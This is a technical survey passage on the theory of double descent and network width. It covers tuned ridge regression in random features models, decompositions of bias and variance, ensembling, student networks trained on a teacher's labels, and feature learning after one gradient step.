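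For hard targets, with $r$ below one half, the tuned error falls as $N^{-2\alpha r}$ when the width is much smaller than $n$. With Ruben and colleagues' exponents, this is about $N^{-0.10}$ for CIFAR-10 and $N^{-0.41}$ for MNIST, so ten times the width removes about 21% of the error on CIFAR-10 and 61% on MNIST. Their measured slopes agreed with these predictions. With noisy labels, the theory predicts that a width of about $n^{0.91}$ is sufficient for CIFAR-10 and $n^{0.71}$ for MNIST, much closer to the number of samples than in the easy case.

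Later work uses the same equations for other problems. *The φ Curve* predicts the norm of the fitted weights, and *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) analyses a student network fitted to a teacher network's labels. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) examines the power-law assumption by tracking how a power law in the data passes through a random first layer of finite width. If the layer is wider than the input, the nonlinearity can extend the power-law decay across all $N$ features.

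### Trained ReLU networks with a strong signal

The theorem covers only networks with a fixed first layer. Wang and Lin (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study ReLU networks with both layers fitted and argue that double descent still occurs under the best choice of regularisation.

The penalty, the scaled variation norm, is $\sum_i |a_i|\,\lVert w_i\rVert$, where $w_i$ includes the unit's bias weight. Doubling a ReLU unit's first-layer weights and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged. Among the equivalent ways to write a unit, an ordinary squared penalty on all the weights is smallest when $|a_i| = \lVert w_i\rVert$, so the two penalties have the same minimisers up to this rescaling.

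Wang and Lin measure the size of the target by a norm $\lVert f_*\rVert_S$, the smallest total weight with which an infinitely wide ReLU network can represent it. For the best possible solution of the penalised problem, they prove that the risk is at most a constant times

$$\lVert f_*\rVert_S^2\,N^{-(d+3)/d} + \big(\sigma^2+\lVert f_*\rVert_S^2\big)\min\!\left(\frac{N d\log n}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}\right).$$

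The first term is the error from approximating the target with $N$ units. The second is the error from estimating the weights, which rises with width and then levels off because units active on the same training inputs end up with parallel weight vectors. The number of possible activation patterns depends on $n$ and $d$ but not on $N$, so once the network is wide enough, extra units add no new directions.

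The bound has a narrow valley where the two terms balance and a second, flat valley at large width. The second is lower when the signal is strong, which here means

$$\frac{\lVert f_*\rVert_S^2}{\sigma^2+\lVert f_*\rVert_S^2} > \left(\frac12\right)^{(2d+3)/d}\left(\frac{n}{d\log n}\right)^{3/(2d)} .$$

If $d$ is much larger than $\log n$, the right side is close to $1/4$, so the condition is roughly $\lVert f_*\rVert_S^2/\sigma^2 > 1/3$. The norm $\lVert f_*\rVert_S$ measures the weight needed to build the target, not the target's variance, so this ratio is not the label signal-to-noise ratio.

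In the example with $d = 6$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the ratio must exceed about 0.64. The required ratio rises with more data, and for $d = 6$ no signal is strong enough beyond about 68,000 samples. The first valley then has the lower bound, because its bound falls faster with $n$.

This is weaker evidence for double descent than an exact error curve. The condition compares two upper bounds without their unknown constants, and a hump in an upper bound does not imply a hump in the error. The hump is also not at the interpolation threshold. With $d = 6$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\lVert f_*\rVert_S^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, the expression is 0.44 at three units, 0.50 at five, and 0.41 in the infinite-width limit. Five units have 40 parameters, far fewer than the 1,000 samples. Wang and Lin call every width beyond the hump overparametrised, but the term usually applies only once there are as many parameters as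 samples, which here takes about 125 units.

Their comparison with random features is firmer, since it rests on a lower bound. For some targets of norm at most $M$, the root-mean-square error of random features regression is at least a constant times

$$\frac{M}{d\,\min(N,n)^{2/d}},$$

even with the ridge tuned to the target. The reason is that the $N$ random functions are fixed before the network has seen any data, and in high dimensions no such set comes close to every target in the class. With $d = 20$, halving the lower bound takes about 1,000 times as many features and samples. For wide trained networks, about 16 times as many samples halve the upper bound on the same error, apart from logarithmic factors.

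### What remains of double descent

For random features and a fixed target, tuning the ridge removes both the peak and the rise before it, so the error only falls with width, towards that of the infinitely wide network. Simon and colleagues also show that, at any fixed ridge, the bias falls with width if one averages over training sets. Any rise in the curve therefore comes from variance, which the tuned ridge limits. Above the critical label signal-to-noise ratio, the best ridge at infinite width is zero, so the tuned and ridgeless curves end at the same error and differ only at finite width.

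The advantage of wide networks over narrow ones therefore does not depend on the second descent, but its size depends on the task. In the noisy example above, increasing the width beyond $N = 1{,}000$ has almost no benefit, whereas with clean labels and an easy target, extra width still helps a lot far past the threshold. If adding features also dilutes the signal, the error rises with width even when regularisation is tuned.

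No comparable theorem covers networks with a trained first layer. Nakkiran and colleagues found experimentally that the test error of convolutional networks also fell steadily with size when the penalty on the squared weights was tuned. But in networks with a quadratic activation the best width can be finite, so the result for random features does not hold for every trained network.

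## How width averages out the randomness of the first layer

Two random features models of the same width, fitted to the same training data, make different predictions because each has its own random first layer. Their predictions get closer as the networks get wider. In the ridgeless formulas above, all of the improvement past the interpolation threshold comes from this effect, although part of that improvement looks at first like a reduction in label noise.

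### Bias and three kinds of variance

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, split the test error by averaging out one source of randomness at a time:

- Noise variance is the scatter of the predictions when one redraws only the label noise.
- Initialisation variance is the scatter when one redraws the first layer, after averaging over the label noise.
- Sampling variance is the scatter when one redraws the training inputs, after averaging over both the label noise and the first layer.
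- Bias is the squared gap between the target and the prediction averaged over all three.

They calculated each term in the proportional limit with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but does not prove them. Simulations with $d = 200$ closely matched the calculations. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, obtained the same bias and the same total variance using random matrix theory.

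Without a ridge, the terms are simple. Take a linear target of variance one, and let $u$ be the unexplained fraction from the random features theory, evaluated at $\min(N,n)/d$ features per input dimension. The bias is $u^2$. Past the threshold, the initialisation variance is

$$u\,\frac{n}{N-n},$$

and the noise variance is $\tau^2 n/(N-n)$ plus a constant. The table splits the risk in the earlier ReLU example with noisy labels, where $n/d = 3$ and $\tau^2 = 0.5$.

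| $N/d$ | Bias | Sampling variance | Initialisation variance | Noise variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.017 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.096 | 0.018 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 2.7 | 0.027 | 0.008 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 3.3 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| limit | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

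Bias and sampling variance stop changing at $N = n$. Past that point the fitted weights still lie in an $n$-dimensional subspace, so adding features does not let the averaged network express anything new. The other two terms diverge at the threshold in proportion to $1/|N/n - 1|$, because the fit amplifies both the label noise and the part of the target that the features cannot represent. That part depends on the first layer, so the amplified errors differ from one network to the next.

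Initialisation variance vanishes at infinite width, but some noise variance remains.

### Variance with no single source

How much of the variance is attributed to each source depends on the order of averaging. Suppose a prediction is off by $ab$, where $a$ depends on the first layer and $b$ on the training data, and each is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The error has variance one, and averaging over either variable gives zero whatever the value of the other. Someone who averages over $a$ first will therefore attribute all the variance to the first layer, and someone who averages over $b$ first will attribute it all to the data.

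Adlam and Pennington show that the interpolation peak poses the same problem. An earlier split of the variance by Neal and colleagues would attribute the peak to "optimisation", which includes the random initial weights. Reversing the order of averaging would attribute it to sampling.

Their alternative treats the sources symmetrically. The variance due to one source alone is the variance of the prediction after averaging over all the others. The interaction of two sources is the variance they explain together beyond what each explains alone, and a further term covers the interaction of all three. They prove that this is the only symmetric split in which the variance explained by any group of sources is the sum of the terms within that group.

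With three sources there are seven terms, of which two are zero here: label noise alone, and label noise with the first layer. The effect of a noisy label depends on which input carries it, so it cancels in the average over inputs. Of the other five, only two diverge at the threshold:

- the interaction of the first layer with the training inputs
- the interaction of the first layer, the inputs and the label noise.

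D'Ascoli and colleagues use "initialisation variance" for the sum of the first-layer term and the first of these interactions. At $N/d = 3.3$ in the example, the first layer contributes 0.11 and the interaction 1.34. Their noise variance of 5.2 consists of 0.16 from noise and inputs, which stays constant as the width grows, and 5.0 from the three-way interaction.

Papers also differ on whether bias peaks, falls or stays constant past the threshold, mostly because they define bias differently. The next table applies three of these definitions to the same example.

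| Prediction averaged over | Bias, $N/d = 3.3$ | Bias, $N/d = 10$ | Bias, limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise only (Mei and Montanari) | 1.48 | 0.090 | 0.028 |
| All training data (Rocks and Mehta) | 0.13 | 0.051 | 0.021 |
| Training data and first layer (Adlam and Pennington) | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Rocks and Mehta object that the last definition gives the bias of an ensemble, meaning an average of many networks, rather than the bias of the single network under study. This objection is fair if only one network will be trained, since the first layer is then part of the model. The last definition is more useful here because it separates the error that averaging can remove from the rest.

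### Why the excess error falls as 1/N

The ridgeless formulas above give this rate through the factor $n/(N-n)$. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (Geiger, Jacot and colleagues, 2019) derives the same rate by a rougher argument that also applies to deep networks and real data. For a two-layer network with a fixed first layer, the argument has three steps.

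1. The first layer affects the predictions only through the kernel $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x'\rangle)$. This is an average of $N$ independent terms, so it typically differs from its infinite-width value by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, in *Double-Descent Curves in Neural Networks*, likewise find that the finite-width kernel is unbiased with variance of order $1/N$.
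2. Away from the threshold, the fitted function depends smoothly on the kernel. It therefore fluctuates by the same order, $1/\sqrt{N}$.
3. Write the fitted function as $\bar f + \delta$, where $\bar f$ is its average over first layers. Since $\delta$ averages to zero, the cross term in the squared error vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar f + \delta - f_*\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar f - f_*\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

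The last term is the square of a quantity of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the excess error is of order $1/N$. In principle, $\bar f$ also changes with width, but in the ridgeless random features model this does not add to the excess error past the threshold, where bias and sampling variance are constant.

Classification error measures how often the predicted sign is wrong, so it needs a further heuristic. A fluctuation $\delta$ shifts the boundary between the two predicted classes by a distance proportional to $\delta$. If the boundary of $\bar f$ is close to the best possible one, a shift in either direction raises the error by an amount proportional to $\delta^2$.

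Geiger and colleagues state these laws in terms of the number of parameters $P$, with fluctuations falling as $P^{-1/4}$ and excess error as $P^{-1/2}$. In a deep network whose hidden layers all have width $N$, most weights connect one hidden layer to the next, so $P$ grows as $N^2$ and the laws become $N^{-1/2}$ and $N^{-1}$. In a two-layer network $P$ grows only as $N$, so applying their exponents directly to its parameter count would give rates that are too slow.

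They tested this on MNIST with networks of five hidden layers, trained to tell even digits from odd ones. The training set had 10,000 images, reduced to their first ten principal components, and the test set had 50,000. They fitted the test error as a plateau of 5.4% plus $6.4\,P^{-1/2} - 49\,P^{-3/4}$. Here $P$ is about $4N^2$, so the excess is roughly

$$\frac{3.2}{N} - \frac{17}{N^{3/2}} .$$

The excess is 1.1 percentage points at width 160 and 0.5 at width 500. It falls by a factor of about 2.4 over this range, whereas a pure $1/N$ law would give 3.1, so the correction still matters at widths of a few hundred.

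The second step fails near the threshold, where the fluctuations become very large. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, explain how this happens in a classifier that must fit every training label with a margin of one. If the size of the function is fixed, a network just past the threshold width $N_c$ can achieve only a small margin, proportional to $N - N_c$. To reach a margin of one, training must scale the function up by a factor proportional to $1/(N-N_c)$. The exponent is the same whether the distance from the threshold is measured in width or in parameters, because the two distances are proportional close to the threshold.

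They also report fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ in both lazy training and feature learning. In a network with one hidden layer, the initial weights of the $N$ hidden units are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the sampling error, which is also of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, carries over to the trained function.

### Averaging several networks

If first-layer randomness causes the excess error, averaging the predictions of several networks with independent first layers should remove it without any increase in width. For random features the effect is exact. Averaging $K$ networks trained on the same data divides every term that involves the first layer by $K$, so past the threshold the ridgeless risk for a linear target becomes

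$$R_\infty + \frac{\tau^2 + u}{K}\cdot\frac{n}{N-n} .$$

A single network $K$ times as wide has $n/(KN-n)$ where the average of $K$ networks has $n/\big(K(N-n)\big)$. The two are almost equal once $N$ is much larger than $n$. In the example, one network with $N/d = 10$ has a risk of 0.47, the average of three has 0.28, and a single network three times as wide has 0.26. Averaging achieves 90% of the wider network's reduction in risk. The three networks also take less computation to fit. As d'Ascoli and colleagues note, ridge regression involves inverting an $N \times N$ matrix, and with standard methods three small inversions take about a ninth of the work of the large one.

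Near the threshold, averaging two networks can be better than doubling the width of one. Two networks with $N/d = 1.5$ have a mean risk of 1.12 each, and averaging them reduces the risk to 0.66, whereas doubling the width of one puts it exactly at the peak. Ruben and colleagues proved that one wide network is better than several narrow ones with the same total number of features, but their theorem assumes a tuned ridge, so it does not contradict this result.

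Just below the threshold, at $N/d = 2.7$, a single network has a risk of 6.1. Averaging the predictions of infinitely many such networks lowers the risk to 0.187, slightly below the 0.189 of an infinitely wide network. An infinite ensemble of networks narrower than $n$ behaves like kernel regression with an added ridge, which helps slightly when the labels are this noisy. With clean labels, the added ridge raises the risk from 0.028 to 0.035. d'Ascoli and colleagues also found that the best width for an ensemble can lie below the threshold, especially with noisy labels, few samples or many networks.

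They also found that an infinite ensemble with almost no ridge did better than a single network with a tuned ridge at every width shown. The labels in that comparison had a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, far above the critical ratio of 2.75 for the ReLU, so a ridge could help only a little at large width.

Averaging over training sets instead also removes the peak, because both divergent terms involve the data as well as the first layer. Adlam and Pennington call this bagging, although in their calculation every network gets a fresh training set, whereas ordinary bagging resamples a single one. Their simulations with tanh features, $d = 8{,}192$ and $n = 16{,}384$ agreed with the formulas for both kinds of averaging.

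For a fixed number of fits, their formula for the best ratio of training sets to first layers gives about 0.5 at $N/d = 1.5$ in the running example and about 5.5 at $N/d = 10$. The ratio is higher for wide networks because they have little first-layer variance left to remove. This comparison covers only computation, though, and fresh training sets are usually scarcer. Splitting the existing data requires no new samples but leaves each network with fewer. When d'Ascoli and colleagues split the data between two very wide networks, the error fell for noisy labels and rose for cleaner ones.

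In the MNIST experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained 20 networks from different random weights at each size. The mean error of the single networks peaked at the threshold and then fell slowly. The error of the averaged network was almost constant past the threshold, so an ensemble of fairly narrow networks did about as well as an ensemble of much wider ones. In a separate test at width 60, the remaining excess error fell in inverse proportion to the number of networks averaged, as the argument predicts. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the best use of a given computing budget is to average several networks somewhat wider than the threshold.

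Geiger, Petrini and Wyart repeated the test with two hidden layers and 5,000 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Averaging 20 networks removed the double descent at each of three output scales, ranging from feature learning to lazy training.

Ensembling does not always flatten the error curve. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained five-layer networks on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and scaled the output to control how lazy the training was. In the lazier case, the error of a 20-network ensemble was nearly constant past the threshold of about 30 units per layer. With a scale ten times smaller, the ensemble's error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. This rise does not appear in random features theory, and d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that feature learning may be responsible.

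### A wide student of a narrow teacher

A second network can also remove initialisation variance by learning from the first one's predictions. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a student trained only on a weaker teacher's outputs predicts better than the teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that an infinitely wide student can reduce the error to the order of the square of its teacher's error.

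The teacher has $N_T$ random features and fits a noise-free target of variance one with unlimited data, so its error comes only from its finite width. The student is trained on the teacher's predictions for unlimited inputs. Its output weights start at zero, and training uses gradient descent with early stopping.

The gain is possible because most of a good teacher's error is initialisation variance. If one teacher leaves a fraction $u$ of the target unexplained, the average over all possible teachers is $(1-u)f_*$. The teacher's error therefore splits as

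$$u = u^2 + u(1-u),$$

where the first term is bias and the second is initialisation variance. With ReLU features, a linear target and $N_T/d = 10$, the error is 0.039, of which only 0.0015 is bias. Averaging infinitely many teachers would leave just that bias.

The student gets close to this with one teacher because it learns different components of the teacher's function at different speeds. After training for time $t$, it has learned a share $1 - e^{-\eta_i t}$ of component $i$, where $\eta_i$ is the kernel's eigenvalue. For polynomial components of degree $k$, the eigenvalue is of order $d^{-k}$ (with the weight and input scaling used here), so the student learns linear functions much sooner than quadratic ones. The teacher's random error lies mostly in components at or beyond the limit of what $N_T$ features can represent, where the eigenvalues are small. If training stops in time, the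 student has learned the target but little of that error. In the example, the paper's formula gives a student error of about 0.0016 when $d$ is large, about 23 times lower than the teacher's.

The student cannot do better than the square. If the target has variance $v_i^2$ in component $i$ and the teacher leaves a fraction $u_i$ of it unexplained, the student's bias is at least

$$\sum_i u_i^2 v_i^2 \;\ge\; \Big(\sum_i u_i v_i^2\Big)^2,$$

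by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the right side is the teacher's error squared. A target made of a single polynomial degree $k$ attains this rate. With $N_T = d^{\alpha}$ and $\alpha$ above $k$, the teacher's error is of order $d^{-(\alpha-k)}$ and the student's is of order $d^{-2(\alpha-k)}$. Simulations with a quadratic target, $N_T = d^3$ and $d$ up to 28 matched the formula closely.

The gain shrinks or disappears in several cases:

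- The student stops too early. Until it has learned the target's components, its error stays of order one.
- The student stops too late. Once it has learned components of degree $\alpha$ and above, its error is of the same order as the teacher's, and with unlimited training it reproduces the teacher exactly.
- The teacher is too narrow for part of the target. Suppose that $N_T = d^3$ and the target is quadratic except for a share of order $1/d$ in degree four. The teacher misses almost all of that share and the student cannot recover it, so both errors are of order $1/d$.
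- The target's components need different stopping times. With $N_T = d^5$ and a degree-four share of order $d^{-5}$, the teacher's error is of order $d^{-3}$ and the best student's is $d^{-5}$, short of the $d^{-6}$ that squaring would give.

The results for ReLU features depend on the assumption that Gaussian features give the same errors. Oliveira and Paquette expect a finite student to behave similarly if it is wide enough, but they do not determine how wide it must be.

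Besides early stopping, limiting the number of teacher-labelled inputs can keep a student from copying its teacher's errors. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) do this and train the student to convergence without a ridge penalty. The minimum-norm fit then lies in a subspace with only as many dimensions as there are labels, so the student cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. In linear regression, this can let the student outperform a teacher with the same features.

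In random-feature models where the student is wider than its teacher, the conditions for the student to improve on the teacher depend on whether labels or student features are scarcer. If labels are scarcer, the student needs enough of them to learn the signal, but not so many that it also learns the teacher's errors. If student features are scarcer, the student's width must exceed a threshold, above which more labels help.

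## Learned features after one or a few gradient steps

In the results so far, the first layer stays fixed or nearly fixed, and width helps by averaging out the randomness in its initial weights. Real training also changes the features. Exact results exist for networks whose first layer is trained for one or two gradient steps. In most of these networks, each hidden unit moves less as the width grows, but the units together can still carry a strong signal about a direction that is hard to detect in any single unit.

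### One step leaves a spike

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed a procedure with two stages:

1. Draw all the weights at random. Keep the output weights as they are and take one gradient descent step on the first layer, using $n$ samples.
2. Freeze the new first layer and fit the output weights by ridge regression on $n$ fresh samples.

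The fresh samples keep the learned features independent of the regression data, which makes the analysis much easier. The closest practical case is pretraining, where the features are learned on one dataset and the readout is fitted on another.

The network is $f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle)$. Each initial output weight $a_i$ has typical size $1/\sqrt N$, so the output starts near zero. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and a constant shift gives the activation mean zero. With a step size of $\eta\sqrt N$, where the $\sqrt N$ cancels the factor in front of the sum, the weights of unit $i$ change by

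$$\eta\,a_i\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \big(y_j - f(x_j)\big)\,\sigma'(\langle w_i,x_j\rangle)\,x_j .$$

Two approximations simplify this. The output $f(x_j)$ is close to zero, and the slope $\sigma'$ can be replaced with its average, which is the linear coefficient $\mu_1$ from the random features theory. This leaves

$$w_i \;\to\; w_i + \eta\mu_1 a_i\,\hat\beta, \qquad \hat\beta = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n y_j x_j .$$

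Every unit moves along nearly the same direction $\hat\beta$, and only the distance and sign differ, so the change in the weight matrix is nearly rank one. Ba and colleagues proved that the rest of the change is smaller than the rank-one part by a factor of about $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

The direction $\hat\beta$ is useful because its expected value is $\beta$, the coefficient vector of the target's linear part. With finite data it also contains noise. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, give the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which in the notation used here is

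$$A = \frac{F_1^2}{F_1^2 + \frac dn\,(F_1^2+F_*^2+\tau^2)} .$$

$A$ is 2/3 in the earlier example, which has $n/d = 3$, a linear target of variance 1 and label noise of variance 0.5. Raising $n/d$ to 10 increases $A$ to 0.87. If the target has no linear part, $A$ is zero and the gradient step learns nothing about the target.

Whether the change is visible as a spike in the singular values of the first layer depends on the width. Let $\theta^2 = \eta^2\mu_1^2\lVert\hat\beta\rVert^2$, which is the total squared length of all $N$ shifts. The random weights alone have singular values up to $1+\sqrt{N/d}$. Ba and colleagues proved that a spike separates from them only if $\theta^2 > \sqrt{N/d}$, and that the squared cosine between its direction and $\beta$ is then

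$$A\left(1-\frac{N/d+\theta^2}{\theta^2(\theta^2+1)}\right).$$

(Their statement leaves the label noise out of $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert$. The version here includes it, as Moniri and colleagues do.)

The table shows this for the same example with ReLU units and $\eta = 4$, which gives $\theta^2 = 6$. The middle column gives the ratio, $1+\theta^2 d/N$, of the summed squared weights of all units along $\hat\beta$ to the sum along any other direction.

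| $N/d$ | Weight along $\hat\beta$, relative to other directions | Squared cosine of spike with $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.06 | no spike |

In simulations, Ba and colleagues also saw a spike in the kernel matrix of the new features on fresh data, and the spike's eigenvector correlated with the fresh labels. They conjectured that Gaussian equivalence predicts both the spike and the correlation. Wang, Wu and Fan later characterised the spike and its alignment with the test labels in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (2024).

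### A constant step stops helping in very wide networks

For a constant step size $\eta$, Ba and colleagues proved that one gradient step lowers the test error at every ratio of samples, width and dimension. The proof assumes an odd activation and a single-index target, which is a function of one direction in the input, with a nonzero linear part. With plenty of data, a larger constant $\eta$ lowers the error more.

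Even with this gain, the network behaves like a noisy linear model, so its risk cannot fall below the variance of the nonlinear part of the target. This remains true after any fixed number of steps of this size, because Gaussian equivalence still holds. The gain also vanishes as $N/d$ grows. In the paper's simulations (tanh units, $d = 512$, $n/d = 5$), it was largest at moderate widths.

Ba and colleagues suggest that wide networks gain less because their random features already predict well. A second reason is that, at $N/d = 100$ in the table, the features are only 6% stronger along $\hat\beta$ than along any other direction, so ridge regression on them is almost the same as before the step. To keep the advantage along $\hat\beta$ constant, $\eta^2$ has to grow in proportion to $N/d$.

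### How strong the signal is in each unit and in all of them

Suppose the step size grows with network width as $\eta = N^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is unrelated to the decay of kernel eigenvalues. Since $a_i$ is about $N^{-1/2}$, the step shifts the preactivation of unit $i$ by about $N^{\alpha-1/2}$, compared with an initial size of one. The learned signal per unit therefore falls with width for every $\alpha$ below 1/2.

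Write $\hat s = \langle\hat\beta,x\rangle$ for the projection of the input on the learned direction. After the step, unit $i$ outputs

$$\sigma\big(\langle w_i,x\rangle + \eta\mu_1a_i\,\hat s\big).$$

Expanding this in powers of the shift gives a term in $\hat s$, a term in $\hat s^2$ and so on. The term of degree $q$ has a size of about $N^{q(\alpha-1/2)}$, so the squared signal per feature is of order $N^{q(2\alpha-1)}$. By the pooling rule, $N$ such features have a pooled signal of order

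$$N\cdot N^{q(2\alpha-1)} = N^{1+q(2\alpha-1)} .$$

The exponent is zero at

$$\alpha = \frac{q-1}{2q},$$

which is 0 for the linear term, 1/4 for the quadratic term, 1/3 for the cubic and 3/8 for the quartic. Below this value, extra width weakens the pooled signal. Above it, extra width strengthens the pooled signal, although each unit still moves less. The next table shows this for $\alpha = 0.3$, leaving out constant factors.

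| $N$ | Squared shift of one unit | Pooled, linear | Pooled, quadratic | Pooled, cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 16 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 250 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 4,000 | 16 | 0.06 |

The pooling rule has two caveats, shared noise and the need to learn the readout, but neither changes the transition points. No pattern in the initial features is strong enough to overwhelm the signal, because the largest singular value of the initial feature matrix is only of order $\sqrt n$. Learning the readout requires a squared signal per feature above roughly $1/n$, which is the same order as $1/N$ in the proportional limit.

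Moniri and colleagues proved that the transitions lie at exactly these points. If $\alpha$ is between $\frac{\ell-1}{2\ell}$ and $\frac{\ell}{2\ell+2}$, the new feature matrix equals the initial one plus $\ell$ spikes and a negligible remainder. The $k$-th spike is proportional to $\hat s^k$, so the readout can use the first $\ell$ powers of $\hat s$. The spike's squared size relative to the initial features is the pooled signal above.

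### What the readout gains at each transition

For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/4, only the linear spike matters. It is so strong that the readout can use $\hat s$ while adding almost nothing to the ridge penalty. The random features then have to fit only the part of $\beta$ orthogonal to $\hat\beta$, which has squared length $(1-A)F_1^2$. The random features formula therefore gives the test error, with $F_1^2$ replaced by $(1-A)F_1^2$. This agrees with the theorem of Moniri and colleagues, in which the gain is $A F_1^2$ times a factor that does not depend on the target.

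The table compares the ridgeless risk before and after such a step in the same example.

| $N/d$ | Random features | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| 3.3 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| limit | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The gradient step helps narrow networks most, because their random features miss much of the target. The peak at $N = n$ remains, since ridge regression still fits $N$ weights to $n$ noisy samples and one good direction does not change the conditioning of the others. Unlike a step of constant size, this step lowers the risk somewhat at any $N/d$. It helps more with clean labels, where it divides the risk by $1+n/d$, here four, at every width.

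However, the trained network uses $2n$ samples, because the gradient step has its own batch. An infinitely wide random features model that fits its readout to all $2n$ samples has a risk of 0.09 in the noisy example, about half that of the trained network. For a linear target, it is therefore better to use the extra data to fit the readout, at least at large width. The reason to train the first layer is to learn the nonlinear part of a target, which random features miss.

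The network starts to learn that part at $\alpha = 1/4$, where the readout also gains $\hat s^2$. Misalignment reduces the fit more here than for the linear part, because a quadratic function of $\hat s$ can match only a share $A^2$ of the target's quadratic part. For degree $k$ the share is $A^k$. Moniri and colleagues' formula for the training error implies a smaller share, $\tfrac23A^2$, because their network has no intercept and so cannot subtract the mean of $\hat s^2$.

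One experiment tested the transition with $d = 300$, $n = 1{,}000$, $N = 500$ and two kinds of label with the same total variance. The first was a linear function plus noise, and the second replaced the noise with a quadratic function of the same direction. As the step size grew, the two errors fell together up to about $\alpha = 1/4$ and then separated, because only the second label had a quadratic part to learn. Here $A$ is 0.625, so the theory predicts that the network learns about a quarter of the quadratic part.

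In theory the error is constant between transition points and jumps at each one. At realistic sizes the jumps blur. With $n = 1{,}000$, the quadratic range from $n^{1/4}$ to $n^{1/3}$ covers only step sizes from 5.6 to 10, and Moniri and colleagues note that convergence to the limiting errors can be slow. They leave open what happens exactly at the transition points. They also find that if the target has no linear part, no step size with $\alpha$ below 1/2 changes the limiting error.

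### Steps large enough to move every unit

At $\alpha = 1/2$ the shift of each unit is of the same order as its initial input, and the pooled signal of every degree is of order $N$, so no finite number of spikes describes the features. Ba and colleagues proved an upper bound on the risk in this regime. If both the activation and the target function are the error function erf, the risk after one step is of order $d/n$, so it goes to zero as the number of samples per dimension grows. If both are tanh, the risk falls below the variance of the target's nonlinear part, which is a lower bound on the risk of random features. They stress that these results depend on the pairing of activation and target.

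Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, replaced the bound with a formula for the test error itself. They model the trained first layer as random weights plus a single rank-one spike, and derive the error with the replica method, so the formula is not proved. If $\hat s$ is rescaled to variance one and $r$ is the strength of the spike in each unit, their equivalent features are

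$$h_i = m_0(\hat s) + m_1(\hat s)\,\langle w_i,x\rangle + m_2(\hat s)\,z_i .$$

This is the Gaussian equivalence from the random features theory, except that the three coefficients now depend on $\hat s$. The network can therefore learn nonlinear functions of $\hat s$, but it still treats every other direction linearly.

The first coefficient explains the erf example. When the first step uses plenty of data, this coefficient is the activation averaged over the unit's random part, $m_0(\hat s) = \mathbb E[\sigma(r\hat s+G)]$, where $G$ is a standard Gaussian. For erf, the average is $\operatorname{erf}(r\hat s/\sqrt3)$. The random weights flatten the curve by a factor of $\sqrt3$, so a spike of strength $r = \sqrt3$ restores the target exactly.

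Cui and colleagues mostly assume that all output weights start out equal, so every unit shifts by the same amount. The readout can then combine only two functions of $\hat s$, $m_0(\hat s)$ and $\hat s\,m_1(\hat s)$, however wide the network is. If the target lies outside their span, some error remains that adding units or tuning the ridge penalty cannot remove, although changing the step size changes the two functions. If the initial output weights take $V$ different values, the readout can generally combine $2V$ functions. Extra units expand what the network can express only if they shift by different amounts, as they do with the random output weights used by Ba and colleagues.

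### Test error and width in the simulations

The formula of Cui and colleagues contains $N/d$, both directly and through the spike strength. Their step size $\eta'$ is the full step on the first layer, without the $\sqrt N$ split off, and in terms of it

$$r = \frac{\eta'}{N}\,\mu_1\lVert\hat\beta\rVert .$$

At a fixed step size $\eta'$, doubling the width $N$ halves the spike in each unit. A plot of test error against width therefore reflects both the benefit of more features and the harm from weaker ones. Isolating the effect of width requires increasing $\eta'$ in proportion to $N$.

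Their own plots vary the number of samples instead of the width. With $d = 2{,}000$, the simulated errors of trained networks lay close to the theoretical curves. For a sine target, the nonlinear part has a variance of about 0.064, or 15% of the total. The error of the random features model stayed well above this value, while the error of networks with a trained first layer fell below it, and using more data in the gradient step lowered the error further. In simulations with $N = d = 2{,}000$, a spike strength of only 0.2 was enough to clearly improve on random features.

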